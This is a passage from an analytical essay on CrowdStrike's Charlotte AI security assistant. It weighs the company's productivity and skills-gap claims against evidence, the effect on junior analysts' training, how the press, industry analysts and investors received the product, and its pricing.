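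The interviews include examples of LLM tools that teach staff and tools that make learning unnecessary. One head of security told Thurner and colleagues that new staff got up to speed much faster with an LLM system that wrote training material and tested them on it. The same person praised a tool that writes search queries because "I don't need any technical knowledge". Charlotte AI can do some of both, since it explains unfamiliar commands and writes queries.

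On staffing, Kurtz said in May 2023 that Charlotte AI would lower customers' costs. He also told investors that AI had let Falcon Complete grow quickly at a higher profit margin than the company as a whole. This is some evidence that AI lets a security team serve more customers per employee, but it concerns the older kind of AI that CrowdStrike used before Charlotte.

The size of the shortage is uncertain. ISC2, a membership body for security professionals, estimated it at about 4 million people worldwide in 2023 and 4.8 million in 2024. These figures reflect how many staff organisations say they need, not how many jobs they are advertising. In 2024 respondents blamed the shortage on tight budgets more than on a lack of candidates. ISC2 dropped the headcount estimate from its 2025 study and emphasised missing skills instead. If money is the main obstacle, a cheap assistant could help an employer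 that cannot afford another analyst, but it would not create jobs for people trying to enter the field.

When CrowdStrike cut about 500 jobs, 5 per cent of its workforce, in May 2025, Kurtz wrote in a letter to staff that AI "flattens our hiring curve" and called it a force multiplier throughout the business. CrowdStrike planned to keep hiring engineers and staff who work with customers, and Kurtz did not claim in the letter that Charlotte AI had replaced security analysts. But the letter shows that he expected AI to reduce the number of people a company needs, as well as make each of them better. CrowdStrike now sells Charlotte AI partly as a way to increase capacity "without adding headcount".

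The most serious objection to Kurtz's case is that if software takes over junior work, it may remove the training that produces senior staff, since Tier 3 analysts usually start as Tier 1 analysts. One analyst warned Thurner and colleagues of a generation that relies entirely on LLMs, and asked how many people can still read a conventional map.

Bono's phishing trial offers some indirect support. Analysts with a year's experience or less caught a share of the malicious emails eight or nine percentage points higher than their seniors. Bono suggests this is probably because juniors spend more of their working day on such emails. If so, the skill comes from practice, and analysts get much less of it when an agent closes most of the queue.

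The objection is weaker for work that teaches little. Analysts don't learn threat hunting by pasting addresses between browser tabs, and one analyst in Banstola and colleagues' study said the time saved went into examining tickets in more depth. An assistant could speed up learning if it gathers the evidence and leaves the verdict to a junior analyst, but if it delivers the verdict, or closes the alert before the junior sees it, the junior loses useful practice in judging alerts. Juniors also learn from harmless alerts, because they have to know what normal activity looks like on a particular network to notice what is abnormal.

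Employers could still train juniors by having them work through a sample of alerts the software has already closed and compare their decisions with the software's. This would also catch some of the software's mistakes. But it would use up some of the hours the software had saved, and each employer has a reason to skip it and hire senior staff whom others have trained.

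## How did analysts and the trade press receive the claims?

Few people outside CrowdStrike could test Kurtz's claims in 2023, because Charlotte AI stayed in private preview until February 2024. Journalists and industry analysts mostly worked from the company's announcements, the Fal.Con keynote and interviews with its executives.

### The trade press

Axios' *CrowdStrike adds generative AI assistant to security tools* (2023) was one of the less enthusiastic reports on launch day. It described Charlotte AI as similar to other assistants released in the preceding months, and noted that only a limited group of customers could use it and that CrowdStrike would report its earnings the next day. It added that such assistants "just scratch the surface" of what experts expected AI to do for security, such as automating defences and searching networks for suspicious activity. CrowdStrike's later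 move from chat to agents supports that assessment.

ITPro's *CrowdStrike's new generative AI security tool harnesses human-validated threat data* also discussed the launch alongside Microsoft's and Google's. ITPro quoted CrowdStrike's claim about closing the skills gap without asking for evidence. Comeau (2023) was slightly more careful in *CrowdStrike Launches Virtual Security Assistant Charlotte AI*, describing narrowing the gap as the company's goal.

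Coverage of Fal.Con in September was more positive. CRN printed long extracts from Kurtz's keynote, including "two or three times more productive", without other evidence or opinions to compare them with. VentureBeat spoke to customers but reported their views on replacing several security products with Falcon, not on Charlotte AI. TechSpective's *Fal.Con 2023* (2023) called the model "revolutionary".

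SiliconANGLE came closest to checking the claims. Its article *Cloud security powers CrowdStrike's momentum* (2023), published before Fal.Con, credited CrowdStrike with showing "a real demo versus vaporware" at Black Hat, an August security conference. In a later interview with Kurtz, which CrowdStrike sponsored, SiliconANGLE questioned the keynote demonstration. Kurtz replied that what the company had shown "exists today".

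The demonstration included text-to-speech with a *Star Trek* theme, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inside Charlotte AI's monetization strategy* (2023). Ten days later, in the notes to its podcast episode *Inside the AI, Cloud and Platform Innovations Previewed at Fal.Con 2023* (2023), CrowdStrike said that Charlotte AI was a text interface and did not support voice interaction. The voice feature may have existed inside CrowdStrike, or it may have been staged for the demonstration. Customers did not have everything they saw on stage, although the lack of voice matters little to a security analyst's work.

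Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, made a more modest claim at the same event. He said Charlotte was "not going to make the decision for you" but would supply data and help people decide faster (SiliconANGLE, *Three insights you might have missed from Fal.Con*, 2023). This is easier to believe than the claim that Charlotte would let a Tier 1 analyst get a Tier 3 analyst's results, since much of a senior analyst's value lies in making decisions.

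Dave Vellante, the SiliconANGLE industry analyst who interviewed Kurtz, was optimistic about Charlotte AI. In SiliconANGLE's *A deep dive into the trends shaping the future of cybersecurity* (2023), he said that making a team 5 per cent more productive would add $100,000 to a company's profits, and he thought Charlotte AI could do much better than 5 per cent. He offered no measurement to support this, and the money would reach profits only if the employer spent less on staff or avoided hiring someone. CrowdStrike did not sponsor the segment, but SiliconANGLE's video channel was a paid media partner of the conference.

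### Industry analysts

Craig Kennedy of Aragon Research complained that the launch announcement was "notably lacking in details" about the technology behind Charlotte AI. CrowdStrike partly answered him a day later by naming Amazon's service for renting models. Kennedy also wrote that the product could make a junior employee "as effective as a more seasoned member of the team", citing the amount and quality of CrowdStrike's data. Good data is a reason to expect better answers, but he reported no trial of how junior employees performed with them.

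Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, commented on the subject repeatedly. Its principal analyst Allie Mellen said she was "really excited about the potential" of Charlotte AI in SiliconANGLE's *From burnout to breakthrough* (2023), a CrowdStrike-sponsored interview at Fal.Con, and gave writing incident reports as an example. She also said Forrester's survey data showed that investigation takes security teams by far the longest, so she was enthusiastic about help with a smaller part of the job than Kurtz had in mind.

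Forrester was much harsher in *Generative AI Will Not Fulfill Your Autonomous SOC Hopes*, a post that mocks "the flashiest demos" under invented product names. One of them, "Caroline", seems to allude to Charlotte, though the post never names CrowdStrike. The post calls security chatbots "novel but not useful in the long term" because they don't fit the way security analysts work. Forrester's *Generative AI Innovation In Security Tools Is Finally Getting Interesting* explains that opening a chat window takes people out of their task, and that turning plain language into a search query works well only for simple queries. On that view, Charlotte AI would be more useful for the Outlook question in CrowdStrike's launch post than for the one about lateral movement.

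The first post's deeper objection was about how an assistant would get its data. To answer any question about a company, it would have to train continuously on all the company's data or fetch what it needs from many separate security tools. Forrester considered continuous training too expensive, and fetching unreliable because security tools connect badly with one another.

This objection is weak when a question concerns data Falcon already holds, since Charlotte AI can look that up in one place, but it is strong for data Falcon doesn't collect. CrowdStrike has spent years working on that limitation. At Fal.Con 2023, Kurtz announced that Falcon could now take in data from other vendors' products, which he said customers had requested many times. In 2025 CrowdStrike introduced a gateway that lets Charlotte AI reach outside sources, according to Forrester's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025* (2025).

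Forrester became more favorable toward Charlotte AI as CrowdStrike added automation. Two months after a faulty CrowdStrike update took down 8.5 million Windows machines, Forrester's *CrowdStrike Holds Its Fal.Con Conference* (2024) listed automated triage among the event's "serious innovations". Forrester was puzzled that the company had saved the feature for the last day, when many attendees had gone home.

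A year later, Forrester wrote that CrowdStrike's new agents "do more than merely assist; they act", but judged them years away from autonomy. It expected experienced security analysts to benefit and employers to need fewer people in traditional Level 1 (Tier 1) jobs, which was nearly the opposite of Kurtz's 2023 pitch.

In Forrester's *Gold Rush Or Fool's Gold?* (October 2025), Mellen advised buyers on how to test such products. Some vendors rely on customers to click a thumbs-down button, and others have a second LLM grade the first. Mellen dismissed the use of a second LLM as using something that is sometimes wrong to check something else that is sometimes wrong. Mellen rated expert validation highest, where the vendor's own specialists check every response, usually as part of an MDR service.

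CrowdStrike used such specialists, the Falcon Complete staff, to produce its 98 per cent accuracy figure. But customers who run Charlotte AI with their own staff don't have those specialists checking each new answer. The figure measures how the system performed on a set of earlier alerts, which is useful but falls short of Mellen's standard.

Forrester's 2026 assessment of extended detection and response (XDR) products, which combine data from laptops, user accounts and cloud systems, was favourable to CrowdStrike. The research firm called CrowdStrike's AI agents "a clear differentiator" and praised the company's testing and validation, according to TechIntelPro. CrowdStrike also advertises that Gartner, another research firm, named it a Leader in integrated security operations centre (SOC) systems in a 2026 ranking. That ranking covers a whole system, so it doesn't show how much Charlotte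 AI contributes. Forrester's praise is more specific, but the agents it covers did not exist when Kurtz made his promises.

### Financial analysts and the share price

Seventeen financial analysts asked questions on the 31 May 2023 earnings call, and four of them asked mainly about AI. Their questions covered new threats, building LLMs, revenue and profit margins. Ittai Kidron of Oppenheimer asked how soon AI would let the company raise its long-term margin targets. Burt Podbere, the chief financial officer, expected margins to keep improving but gave no date, according to Insider Monkey's transcript. Nobody asked Kurtz for evidence that a Tier 1 analyst would get a Tier 3's results. Financial analysts are there to value the company, so they had little reason to test this claim, which was his boldest.

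CrowdStrike's shares fell more than 11 per cent in after-hours trading that day. Baystreet.ca's *CrowdStrike Collapses on Q1 Earnings* attributed the drop to slowing revenue growth. Zacks' *CrowdStrike (CRWD) Beats on Q1 Earnings and Revenue Estimates* pointed to an annual revenue forecast mostly in line with market expectations, and to Podbere's remarks that he did not expect the economy to improve that year.

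John DiFucci of Guggenheim Securities raised another weakness on the call. New annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions added in the quarter, had fallen for the first time, dropping about 8 per cent from just over $190 million a year earlier to $174.2 million. None of these explanations involves Charlotte AI. By the next day the shares were down only 1.61 per cent, as NBC Chicago reported, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors saw the product.

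In November 2024, Patrick Colville of Scotiabank called 2024 "the year of Copilots, including Charlotte AI", but said agentic AI was now the topic of the day among investors, according to Refinitiv's *Q3 2025 CrowdStrike Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2024).

### What Charlotte AI would cost

CrowdStrike promised in its launch post that every Falcon user would have Charlotte AI. The next day, answering Hamza Fodderwala of Morgan Stanley, Kurtz called it "foundationally built into the platform" and left separate pricing for later. A customer could reasonably have concluded that Charlotte AI would be included with Falcon, at least at first.

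By September, industry analysts expected CrowdStrike to announce a price at Fal.Con, but it didn't announce one on stage. In the accompanying press release, the company promised only "per endpoint pricing", meaning a price for each protected device, such as a laptop. Vellante said he was "disappointed" in SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike rolls out new cybersecurity products and a competitive edge at Fal.Con* (2023). In their interview, Kurtz gave him only the comparison with a cup of coffee and a promise of discounts for larger customers.

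The brokerage BBAE put Charlotte AI's price at $20 per endpoint per year in *CrowdStrike (CRWD)* (2023), its notes on that December's investor conferences. That is about $1.67 a month, which fits Kurtz's comparison to a cup of coffee. A company with 10,000 devices would have paid $200,000 a year before any discount. According to BBAE, CrowdStrike meant to undercut Microsoft's Copilot.

Pricing per device helps security teams, who ask far more questions during an attack than in a quiet week. In its 2024 data sheet, CrowdStrike promised a predictable price that "won't surge with bursts in usage". But heavy LLM use raises CrowdStrike's own costs. Vellante had predicted at Fal.Con that this expense would lead to a low entry price, extra credits for sale and charges based on use.

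He was largely right. By 2025, CrowdStrike included Charlotte AI and a monthly allowance of credits with six Falcon modules, and sold extra credits in packs. Its 2025 data sheet also listed a separate Charlotte AI module, with an allowance based on the customer's number of devices. CrowdStrike now describes its pricing as "credit-based" in *Charlotte Agentic SOAR Pricing*. A customer that uses up its allowance during a serious incident may have to buy more credits when it most needs the assistant, the problem the 2024 promise addressed.

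CrowdStrike has roughly kept its promise of access for the chat assistant. It wrote in 2025 that "every customer can now access Charlotte AI", although customers needed one of six modules. Its 2026 offer of free monthly credits also requires certain modules, and an administrator has to opt in. The current product's basic tier leaves out the agents that triage and respond to alerts, which are the automation that best fits the claim of "two or three times more productive".

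### Security practitioners

There are few independent accounts from people who used Charlotte AI in 2023, because only the customers CrowdStrike had chosen for the preview could have written them.

Most of the named users since then appear in CrowdStrike's own marketing. Nathan Kelly, a security engineer at TaylorMade Golf, calls the automation in Falcon "intuitive" on the pricing page. Steve Tieland, who runs security operations at the software company Pegasystems, values the controls in AgentWorks and calls it "testable, traceable, capped, and versioned". Both men give specific reasons for liking the product and could lose their jobs if it fails, but CrowdStrike selected the quotations. Neither gives a before-and-after figure or describes a junior employee doing a senior colleague's work.

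Review sites publish opinions from customers CrowdStrike did not pick, though these are a tiny fraction of its customers. An August 2026 copy of G2's *CrowdStrike* page shows a rating of 4.4 out of 5 for Charlotte AI, based on 21 reviews. On PeerSpot, where reviewers give their job titles but not their names, a system architect at a university wrote in September 2026 that Charlotte AI had made the security team "faster than a speeding bullet". The site also lists complaints that the assistant sometimes "thinks" for so long that users have to log out and back in, and that it can't accept PowerPoint or Excel files.

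An engineer at a financial firm said Charlotte AI shortened investigations and gave directions "whenever I get lost in the application". This falls far short of a Tier 3 analyst's results, but CrowdStrike had listed a similar use at launch, helping less experienced people navigate Falcon.
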